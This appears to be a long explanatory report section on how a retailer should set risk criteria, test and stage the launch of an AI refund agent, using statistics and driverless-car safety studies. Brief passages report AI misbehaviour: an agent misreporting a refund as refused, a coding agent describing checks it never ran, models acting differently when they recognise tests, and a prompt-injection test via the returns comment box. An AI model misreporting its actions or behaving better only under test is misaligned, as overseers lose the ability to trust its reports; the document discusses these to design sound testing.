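Under this rule, an organisation keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The retailer should add an extra check that costs $50 a day and stops three wrong payments worth $180, but it can leave out a check that costs $1,000 a day and stops one payment. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) finds references to the rule in guidance on safety cases for automated vehicles.

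The rule requires an organisation to keep reducing risk even after its system outperforms its clerks, and the standard rises as better safeguards become cheaper. But a dangerous system could still pass if it would be very expensive to improve, so the rule needs to be combined with a maximum acceptable risk. It also requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes this as an open problem for driverless cars, because data on human driving may not reflect the situations that automated cars get into.

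#### A fixed maximum rate

The retailer's earlier condition, fewer than five wrong decisions in 1,000, is of this kind. It needs no baseline, and anyone can check the result against it. A related rule from other industries, minimum endogenous mortality, lets a new technology raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die by only a small fraction.

A maximum error rate counts a $5 mistake the same as a $500 mistake unless the organisation weights them. It also allows more harm as use grows. At the same rate of 1 wrong payment in 200, the retailer loses $600 on an ordinary day and $3,000 on a day with five times as many requests. A second limit, on the total loss per day, would cap that harm.

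#### A ban on certain outcomes

Some failures are unacceptable even if a system is safe on average. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints, with net risk as only one of them. They describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A rule against moving until the car has located the injured person would apply even if pulling over is usually safer. They also argue that a car should stop fully at stop signs even if a study showed that rolling through them reduced rear-end collisions.

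Bans work best on actions that the organisation can block. In one of Sure's cases, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent has a record of paying this vendor, but the payment must stay on hold until an approver agrees. The restricted payment function described earlier, which refunds only the card used for the order, enforces a ban in the same way.

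An organisation would be mistaken to promise that its agent will never pay a fraudulent claim, because some frauds look exactly like honest requests. Nolte and colleagues found the same mistake in German regulation, where several clauses require that automated vehicles not endanger life at all. Read literally, those clauses would prohibit the vehicles from operating. Other clauses set two further standards, one that the vehicles be as safe as human drivers and another that they be safer.

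#### Combining them

No single criterion covers everything, so a sensible organisation will use several. Cuneo and colleagues apply more than one to a fictional bank's payment assistant. On average, the assistant must solve customers' problems at least as well as the existing service, in fewer interactions and at no greater cost. It must also pass every critical test case, such as those involving a wrong account or amount, because an average score can hide a few unacceptable errors.

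For the refund agent, the retailer could ban payments to other cards and disclosure of one customer's records to another, and enforce both bans in software. It could require the agent to make wrong payments no more often than its best clerks do. It could apply the same standard to wrong refusals within each main group of customers, so that a good average can't hide a bad result for people with gift cards. After that, it would keep making improvements that cost less than they save.

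An agent can fail these criteria and still be profitable for the retailer. For example, an agent that wrongly pays 1 in 200 fails the human comparison because it makes two more mistakes a day than the average clerk. Those mistakes cost an extra $120, but the agent might save $3,000 a day overall. The retailer may decide to accept the $120 cost, but it should say so openly and change the criterion before the test rather than explain away the result afterwards.

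The organisation that gains from a launch often also sets the criterion for acceptable risk. Salem and colleagues explain that under EU rules for automated driving, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, and unreasonable risk has no precise definition. Koopman and Widen expect companies that care mainly about compliance to read loose definitions in whichever way costs them least. It would help if the criterion needed agreement from someone who doesn't depend on the launch, ideally someone who represents the people exposed to the risk.

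### The case against waiting

A strict criterion has a drawback too, because people go without the benefit while testing continues. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, tried to measure that loss for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

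The researchers ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly people switch to the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe other cars become. The early release saved more lives in every case over the long run and in most cases over the short run. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

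RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, account for 80% of miles after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Most of the gap between the two scenarios must come from the early cars' 20-year head start in getting people to use them. Kalra and Groves stress that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, but that probably explains little of the gap here. The early cars become nearly perfect in 2035, only five years before the late ones go on sale.

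This limits how far the result applies to other systems. The retailer can switch its agent on for every customer in a day, so it does not need to launch early to allow for slow adoption. It is also choosing between launching now and launching next month, and a study of a 20-year delay offers little guidance on a 30-day one, even for cars. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the driverless-car company Waymo, put US road deaths at 39,345 in 2024, or about 108 a day. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent roughly one death every nine days. A month's delay would therefore mean about three more deaths, but a month of testing could well prevent more than that if it found a fault common to the whole fleet.

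The model also assumes that the cars' safety at launch is known. In practice, someone has to establish that a car is 10% safer, and RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for doing so. If a company believed its car was 10% safer and it was really 10% more dangerous, releasing it early would cause additional deaths until the car improved. Waiting for a wider margin gives some protection against that mistake.

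RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had previously worked on Google's driverless car. RAND states that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. The assumptions are open enough for readers to judge the argument without relying on its authors' neutrality.

#### Public backlash

Kalra herself raised the most practical objection, that a crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry, which might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right time to deploy is probably when the cars are between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the report's main result.

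The two scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose an early release might provoke a backlash that eliminated the entire gain of 1.1 million saved lives, and a late release carried no such risk. The early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47%. But if waiting two years removed the risk and lost only 5% of the benefit, a backlash chance of just over 5% would justify the wait. The possibility of a backlash is therefore a weak objection to releasing decades early, but a fairly strong objection to skipping the last round of tests.

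#### Unequal harm

The total number of lives saved does not show who benefits and who is harmed. Airbags, for example, caused an estimated 320 deaths up to the start of 2009 and saved an estimated 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017, according to figures cited by Scanlon and colleagues. Few people would now say that car makers should have waited to introduce them, but early designs were particularly dangerous for some occupants, including those sitting out of position, and manufacturers had to change the design to protect them.

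The people whom driverless cars put at risk may get none of the benefit. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district also has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls in the country, so the figure doesn't prove that the cars behaved worse there, but it shows that testing can concentrate its burden on a few streets. Koopman and Widen add that robotaxis could draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than driving. Total deaths could then rise even if each robotaxi were as safe as a human driver.

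#### Lack of consent

Pedestrians do not agree to a trial of driverless cars, but nor did they agree to share the road with human drivers, many of whom are tired or drunk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Lack of consent is therefore a poor reason to forbid a car that reduces the risk to pedestrians. It does justify checking their risk separately, and refusing a launch that would make passengers safer by putting pedestrians in more danger.

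Together, these objections don't justify waiting for near perfection, but they do suggest that "10% better on average" is too weak a criterion unless the organisation also protects the groups most exposed and leaves a margin for error in its own measurements.

### Thirty more days for the refund agent

The retailer can do a smaller version of the same calculation. Its agent is ready to launch and would save $3,000 a day after subtracting running costs and expected losses. The testing team asks for 30 more days, which would mean forgoing $90,000 in savings (30 × $3,000).

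The team expects the extra month to cut wrong payments from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. That is six fewer a day, at $60 each:

(10 − 4) × $60 = $360 a day

$90,000 ÷ $360 = 250 days

The retailer would have to run the agent for 250 days before the extra testing paid for itself, so it would lose money by waiting if it expects to replace the model after six months.

Now add a rare fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a failure that costs $2 million, such as a leak of customers' records or a fraud that goes unnoticed for months. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the extra testing halves the chance, it saves $100,000 a year, or about $274 a day:

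$90,000 ÷ ($360 + $274) = about 142 days

The retailer would now recover the cost within six months, so the decision reverses. At these estimates, ordinary mistakes still account for more of the saving than the rare fault does. But the retailer can measure ordinary mistakes fairly well and the rare fault hardly at all. If the $360 is wrong by 20% in either direction, the payback time is between about 128 and 160 days, so the retailer should still test. The table shows what happens if the chance of the rare fault is wrong instead and the other figures stay fixed.

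| Yearly chance of the $2 million fault | Saving from halving it, per day | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 250 days |
| 1% | $27 | 232 days |
| 5% | $137 | 181 days |
| 10% | $274 | 142 days |
| 30% | $822 | 76 days |

For a version that will last six months, the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below about 5%, and the retailer has almost no way to tell. In a shadow run lasting the extra 30 days, the agent would judge 60,000 live requests and, at 1 in 200, make about 300 wrong payment decisions, enough to estimate the ordinary error rate. But a fault with a 10% yearly chance would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in that month. Even a full year without the fault would be weak evidence, since that would happen 90% of the time if the yearly chance were 10% and 95% if it were 5%.

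The claim that testing would halve the chance is just as uncertain. If testing removed only a tenth of the risk, the payback time would go back up to 217 days. A team that wants more time can easily pick a figure that favours its case, and so can a sales director who wants to launch. The retailer should ask both to write down their estimates and reasons, then check whether the decision changes anywhere between the two estimates.

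The calculation also leaves out customers' losses from wrong refusals, so the case for testing may be stronger than it looks. And it treats a 10% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $200,000. That is reasonable for a large retailer, but a small one might not survive losing $2 million, which is 667 days of the agent's savings, and should pay more than $200,000 to avoid that risk.

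The retailer can't estimate the rare fault well, so it may do better to limit the damage the fault could do. If tested payment limits capped the worst possible loss at $100,000, halving a 10% chance of that loss would be worth only $14 a day, and the payback time would be 241 days. The retailer could then reasonably skip the extra month of testing for a version it will use for only six months. Payment limits don't prevent leaked records, so the retailer would also have to restrict what the agent can read, or use the 30 days to test for leaks alone.

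## How much testing before launch is enough

Once the retailer has chosen an acceptance criterion, it needs a test that can show whether the agent meets it. If the agent must wrongly pay no more than 1 request in 500, a few weeks of work could provide fairly good evidence that it meets that limit. No practical amount of testing could show that the agent fails only once in a million requests. Several assumptions that make the 1-in-500 limit look easy to verify also don't hold for agents.

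### From possible failures to a test result

The testing team begins by listing the ways the agent could fail. Huo and colleagues recommend having experts in the business read a sample of the agent's **trajectories**, the step-by-step records of its reasoning, actions and their results, because failures that are common in one field may be rare in another. For an agent that handles refunds, the list might include paying the wrong customer, paying twice, misreading an expired offer and revealing someone else's order.

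The team then writes scenarios for each failure. To test for double payment, it might write one request from a customer who has already received a refund by phone, and another from a customer whose first refund is still pending. Each scenario needs a customer history and a description of what counts as a correct result.

Next, the team runs the scenarios in a staging environment, a copy of the live system with dummy accounts. Huo and colleagues advise checking what the agent changed as well as its final reply. An agent could pay a refund and then tell the customer it had refused, and a tester who read only the reply would mark the run as correct.

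The team should also attack the agent, for example by hiding an instruction in the box where customers explain a return. It should inject faults too, which means deliberately breaking something the agent relies on. For example, if the payment system sends the money but never confirms it, a badly designed agent will pay again. Huo and colleagues report that only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, recovery from faults or similar requirements. Frameworks for building agents rarely support fault injection, so a team will often have to build its own tools for it.

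The retailer can also test parts of the system separately. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the language model with a stand-in that gives fixed answers, then automatically checking what the rest of the system does. The retailer could have the stand-in order a $900 refund and check that the payment function blocks it. The result should be the same every time, so the team can easily repeat the check after each change. But the test doesn't measure how often the real model would try to pay $900.

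Because the real model's behaviour varies between runs, the team has to run each scenario more than once. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, argue that how to combine the results depends on the requirement. A strict rule should hold in every run, whereas politeness might need only a majority. They examined three popular testing tools, all of which treated repeated runs as unrelated results.

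*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out a strict pass standard for companies. A scenario that tests a safety rule passes only if every repeat passes, and every such scenario must pass. Ordinary rules can have a lower threshold, such as 95% of scenarios. Even the strict standard is weak with few repeats, because an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs would pass all five repeats of a scenario about 95% of the time.

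Finally, the team compares the results with its criterion. Sometimes there are too few runs to decide, and *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes an "inconclusive" verdict for this. In its example, an agent must pass at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the plausible range for its true pass rate extends down to 78.9%. The team would then have to run more tests, because it can't count an inconclusive result as a pass.

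### What a clean test shows

The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent fails with the same probability *p* on every run, and that the runs are independent, so one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

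(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. If the true rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what the team knew about the agent beforehand.

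A short clean run is therefore very weak evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that a system that completes ten runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 25.9%. The table shows how many clean runs are needed for several targets, how long the retailer would take to receive that many live requests, and how long clerks would take to check them at two minutes each.

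| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Days of live requests | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 100,000 |

The retailer could run old requests in parallel and finish much faster than live traffic allows. But someone would still have to decide whether each answer was right, and 100,000 hours is more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. A second model could do the checking only if the retailer knew that it almost never missed a mistake, and establishing that would require another large test.

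The 95% confidence level is a convention. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on a method for testing AI controllers, gives an example at 90% confidence, where about 45 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate. At 95% confidence, it would take 59 such runs.

#### When the agent fails a run

If the agent fails once, the team has to use the chance of zero or one failures instead:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

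This gives p ≈ 4.7/n, so ruling out 1 in 500 takes about 2,400 runs. With two failures it takes about 3,150.

The team should decide how many failures to allow before it starts. Suppose it plans 1,500 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure and extends the test to 2,400. The extension gives an agent that really fails 1 time in 500 a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. Repeating the whole test is worse. If the team makes small changes that don't help and retests with 1,500 new requests each time, that agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

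A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 fails half as often as the retailer allows, but it would complete 1,500 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. If the team instead ran 9,750 requests and allowed up to 12 failures, that agent would pass about 80% of the time, and one that fails 1 time in 500 would still pass only about 5% of the time. The larger test takes 325 hours of checking rather than 50, which is probably worthwhile if the alternative is to discard a good agent.

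Choosing between two similar agents can require just as much testing. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that it takes hundreds or thousands of runs per option to identify with confidence an agent's best option for recovering from a failure when the options' success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Under the retailer's first criterion, fewer than five wrong decisions in 1,000, an agent that made four mistakes would pass, even though its true error rate could be as high as 9 in 1,000. To keep the true rate below 5 in 1,000, the retailer should apply that limit to the upper bound rather than to the number of mistakes observed.

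### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

For driverless cars, the same formula gives much larger numbers. Kalra and Paddock used it in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

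The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes the fleet has no deaths. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would probably fail the test. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with 20% fewer deaths are safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

Less severe events are easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, about two months of driving, would show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could be very good at avoiding slow collisions in town and still fail badly on a fast road.

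Fleets have since become much larger than 100 cars. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in 2024 across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years. A growing fleet could get there sooner, but it would have to drive on public roads without human drivers before it had the evidence meant to justify doing so. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods, including simulation and pilot studies.

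#### The limits found in 1993

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a test with acceptable error rates would take 342 years.

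They then considered two possible ways round this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing six faults cut a program's chance of failing on each input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

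A retailer would make the same mistake if it had a second model check the refund agent and then multiplied their error rates. If each is wrong once in 500 requests, multiplying gives a joint error rate of one in 250,000. In practice, the second model is more likely to be wrong on requests that the first gets wrong. The second model may still be useful, but the retailer has to measure the error rate of the two together.

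Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a way that is easier to remember. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability, and it then runs for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50%. More generally:

chance of no failure in the next period = time tested ÷ (time tested + next period)

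On this basis, a refund agent that handled 1,500 test requests without a failure would have a 43% chance of getting through its first 2,000 live requests without one. The retailer can accept those odds because a failure costs it about $60, but an airline can't accept similar odds for a failure that destroys an aircraft.

### Using evidence from before the test

The usual reply is that, before testing begins, a developer already knows how it designed the system, which parts it has checked and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines that earlier evidence with the test results.

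The danger is that an over-optimistic starting belief can do most of the work. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger by asking for only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design target. They then assume the least favourable case that is consistent with that belief. For a test with no failures, their formula is approximately

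confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the confidence before the test that the failure rate is at or below the target ε, and p is the highest acceptable rate. For driverless cars with a target 100 times safer than human drivers, the method requires 69 million miles without a death if the developer starts with 90% confidence, and 476 million if the developer starts with 10%. The larger figure is well above the 275 million in *Driving to Safety*.

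The same holds for the retailer. If it were already 90% sure that its agent failed no more than once in 50,000 requests, about 380 clean runs would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 500. If it were only 10% sure, it would need about 2,600.

The dispute is then about where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That is reasonable for the refund agent's payment cap, which is ordinary software, but much less convincing for the language model's judgement about whether a customer deserves a refund.

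A good track record supports a new system less than a developer might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it will succeed in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need to have built eight earlier agents and shown that all of them met the same target.

Prior evidence also loses much of its value when the system changes. Suppose the original car has driven its 69 million miles without a death and the developer releases a new version. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the developer is 99% sure the new version is no worse, the car still needs about 19 million more miles of testing. If the developer is only 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, which is more than the original needed. This loss of value also applies when an organisation replaces its agent's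 model, even if the supplier describes the new one as an improvement.

### Why the calculation is too optimistic for agents

All these figures assume that the team ran a fair test and recognised every failure. For agents, both assumptions are often wrong. This may partly explain why, in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of the companies that test before launch had seen an agent or similar feature pass testing and then fail in front of customers.

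#### Runs that are not independent

Suppose the team's 1,500 runs are 150 requests repeated ten times each. If the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/150, or 1 in 50. Repeats show how much the agent varies on one request, but the team needs different requests to learn how it will handle new ones.

Failures also tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022) give two reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system may receive a series of similar inputs that it handles badly, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and cause more. If the retailer recalled a faulty kettle, the agent might receive 300 nearly identical requests in a day and get all of them wrong, even though its average for the year could still look good.

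Salako and Zhao found that assuming test runs are independent sometimes makes little difference to a reliability claim and sometimes makes it far too optimistic. The safest approach is to treat the calculated number of runs as a minimum and to spread them over different products, seasons and types of customer.

#### Test requests unlike real ones

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. A test on June's requests may be a poor guide to how it will perform in the weeks after Christmas. Old requests also come from customers who were dealing with clerks, and some people will behave differently once they know that software is making the decisions.

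Fraudsters are the hardest case because they can change their methods after the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a stricter statistical test can't prevent interference that begins after testing ends. The agent has no fixed failure rate to measure against someone who is looking for weaknesses, and once one person finds a wording that works, hundreds of others may copy it.

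A shadow run uses real requests, but it also has gaps. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photo of the damage but the clerk paid without asking for one, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the photo. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem for a car that brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would otherwise have happened.

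*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that a record of actions that clerks approved measures the agent's failure rate with a person reviewing it, while the organisation needs to know the rate without one.

#### Several acceptable answers

A task often has more than one correct result. For a late return, the agent might reasonably offer store credit, a partial refund or a replacement. It might also check the returns policy before or after looking up the purchase. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* accepts any valid order of steps unless the order matters, as when the agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening their records.

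This flexibility makes small error rates hard to measure. If two experienced clerks disagree about 1% of requests, a test of 1,500 will contain about 15 disputed cases. The team can't claim a clean result without deciding which clerk is right in each case, and it will be tempted to decide in the agent's favour. It would be better for people who don't know the agent's answer to settle these cases.

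The team should also record the type of each mistake. A log that marks decisions only as "wrong" doesn't separate wrong payments from wrong refusals. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

#### Mistakes that appear later or not at all

Huo and colleagues write that an agent may make a mistake at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. A test that stops at step 20 would record a success. The refund agent takes only four steps, but its mistakes can also surface late. If it closes a case under the wrong order number, nobody may notice until the customer returns something else from that order.

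Some faults produce no warning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 reported faults in four agent projects. Each involved a particular model response that the surrounding software handled badly. In 108 of them, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. In one case, a coding agent described checks it had supposedly carried out on a website, but the log contained none of them.

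The true share of silent mistakes is probably higher than 108 in 255, because users can report only the ones they notice. If the retailer's checkers miss 40% of wrong payments, a clean test of 1,500 rules out only error rates above about 1 in 300, rather than above 1 in 500. The team can estimate how many mistakes the checkers miss by planting known ones among the results.

#### Models that recognise a test

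The bound describes how the agent behaves in tests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some behave differently when they do. A model might recognise a test from placeholder names, unusually tidy records or a request that looks designed to tempt it.

If the agent recognises 90% of the test requests as tests and avoids wrong payments only on those, the other 150 requests are the only useful evidence, and the bound goes back to 1 in 50. If it recognises all of them, a clean result is no evidence of what it will do after launch.

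It is unclear how much test recognition affects results for a routine refund agent. The concern is greatest for highly capable models and for tests of deliberate misbehaviour, which are easier to spot because they have to present an unusual opportunity to misbehave. Using real requests makes recognition harder but may not prevent it, because in a shadow run the payment system has to return made-up confirmations that the model might identify as false. More runs of the same kind don't help, since the agent could recognise those too.

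### What edge-case testing can deliver

Developers of ordinary software can measure what share of a program's instructions their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for an agent, because ten simple requests might run all the code around the refund agent's model and reveal little about how the model handles an unusual request. Huo and colleagues find that, with no accepted alternative, teams rely on their own judgement, for example by grouping users' queries and testing some from each group. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring how many different combinations of tools, sequences of steps and states of the agent's memory the tests cover, but they describe a formal measure as an open research problem.

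Even with a good measure of coverage, a team would not know how often the agent fails. It could test every type of request once without learning whether the agent gets one type wrong 5% of the time.

A team also can't test every case. If a refund request has just 20 features that may or may not be present, such as a gift card, a special offer or a foreign address, there are more than a million combinations. About a dozen well-chosen tests can include every *pair* of features. But the earlier example of the three-for-two offer and the expired gift card depends on at least three features, so those tests could miss it.

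A team can test well for hazards it already knows about. It can keep a scenario for each past failure and rerun it after every change, so that old faults don't return unnoticed. It can also thoroughly test enforced limits such as payment caps, because they are much simpler and more predictable than a language model.

#### Testing rare situations directly

A team can learn about a known rare situation without waiting for it to occur. Suppose 1 request in 5,000 involves the expired gift card and the special offer. The retailer would see one every two or three days. If the team instead creates 300 different examples and the agent handles all of them correctly, the agent probably fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. The situation would then cause a failure in fewer than 1 request in 500,000 overall:

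1/5,000 × 1/100 = 1/500,000

Showing an overall rate that low with ordinary requests would take 1.5 million clean runs. The 300 examples bound the rate only for this one situation, but that may be the one that worries the retailer.

**Importance sampling** applies this idea to a whole test. The team includes rare situations much more often than they occur in real use, then gives failures in them less weight to compensate. If the gift-card case makes up 20% of the test but 0.02% of real requests, each failure on it counts for one-thousandth as much. Car developers use similar methods in simulation to reach dangerous situations sooner.

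The answer depends on the accuracy of the estimated frequency and the simulation. If the gift-card case actually makes up 1 request in 500, the bound is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods usually need detailed data or a validated simulation, and cite earlier calls for a firmer basis for deciding when to stop testing. A simulated fraudster uses only the tricks that somebody has programmed or that a model can invent.

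#### Diminishing returns

Testing finds frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

They also cite a study of large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Searching for such a fault would be hard to justify in a program with one user, but across 10,000 copies the fault would appear about twice a year. A supplier whose agent serves thousands of companies therefore has reason to keep testing long after any one of its customers would stop.

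Fixing a rare fault may introduce a common one. This is a particular concern with agents, because a new sentence in the instructions can affect how the model handles every request. After a late fix, the team needs new evidence for the whole agent, and a very rare fault may not be worth the extra work.

A team can roughly estimate the chance that its next test run will reveal a new type of failure. The statistician I. J. Good developed the method from an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the total number of runs. If the team has seen four types once each in 10,000 runs, the chance is about 4 in 10,000. At 2,000 requests a day, the retailer can expect up to about four new types of failure in the first five days after launch. The method does not estimate how serious those failures will be.

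### When to stop

The retailer can reasonably stop testing when more tests are unlikely to change its decision. For ordinary mistakes, that is when the upper bound on their rate meets the criterion on varied, realistic requests that the team did not use while developing the agent. The retailer should set the number of runs and permitted failures before testing, and leave some margin for mistakes its checkers missed.

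A bound on the average isn't enough for the known serious failures. Each one should have either its own test scenarios or an enforced limit that the team has tried to get round. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that a set of tests with no critical failures doesn't prove that the probability of such failures is zero. This is another reason for the retailer to use software to enforce its ban on payments to other cards, since no number of clean runs could prove that the agent will never attempt one.

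For the remaining failures, those nobody has thought of, the retailer should check whether recent scenarios are still turning up new and serious problems. It should continue testing if they are. Once they produce only minor variations on known mistakes, it should compare the cost of another month of testing with what that month is likely to prevent, as in the earlier payback calculation.

For the refund agent, a reasonable plan might be to test 9,750 ordinary requests and 300 examples of each of ten rare situations. Checking them at two minutes each would take 425 hours, or about two weeks for five people. The retailer would then have decent evidence about ordinary mistakes and the ten rare situations, but almost none about a one-in-a-million fault. It should launch only if the agent's payment cap and restricted access to customer records would limit the loss from such a fault to an amount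 that the retailer and its customers could bear. Otherwise, it should narrow what the agent can do, because a third week of testing would add very little evidence about such faults.

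## Releasing in stages, with automatic stops

After testing, the retailer will know roughly how often its agent makes ordinary mistakes, but it won't have seen the agent pay real money without a clerk involved. A staged release lets the retailer observe this while the agent handles so few requests that the retailer can afford its mistakes. Circuit breakers limit the damage when a fault is worse or faster than expected.

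### Five stages for the refund agent

The table gives one reasonable plan. The retailer should write down the conditions before the shadow run begins, for the same reason it sets its acceptance criterion before testing.

| Stage | Entry condition | Minimum time | What the retailer measures | Who may move to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all requests | The agent passed its tests | 14 days (28,000 decisions) | Disagreements with clerks, and who was right | Head of testing |
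| Suggestions only | Upper bound on wrong payments is below 1 in 500 | 7 days (14,000 suggestions) | How often clerks overrule the agent; payment faults | Head of customer service |
| 1% of live requests | Staff have tested the circuit breakers and the switch back to clerks | 3 days (60 decisions) | Every decision, payment and message | Head of customer service |
| 10%, then 50% | No unexplained payments; no more complaints than clerks get | 14 days, then 7 (2,800 and 7,000 decisions) | Error rate, complaints, card disputes | Heads of customer service and finance, together |
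| Full use | Results at 50% still meet the criterion | No end date | A daily sample of decisions | Same two people, for any wider permissions |

In the shadow run, staff mainly need to check the requests on which the agent and the clerk disagreed. If they disagree on 2% of requests, staff have 560 cases to settle, which takes about 19 hours. Staff should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, since the agent and the clerk can make the same mistake.

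In the suggestions stage, a clerk sees each proposed decision and accepts or changes it. Accepted refunds go through the agent's own payment function, so this is the first time the retailer sees that function move real money. If clerks change few decisions, that is only weak evidence that the suggestions are good, because busy clerks may accept bad ones.

At 1%, the agent acts alone on about 20 requests a day. The retailer should pick customers at random rather than requests, or a customer refused by a clerk could keep resubmitting until the agent gets the case. Starting with small domestic refunds would be safer, but good results on those would be weak evidence of how well the agent handles foreign orders, which would then need their own 1% stage.

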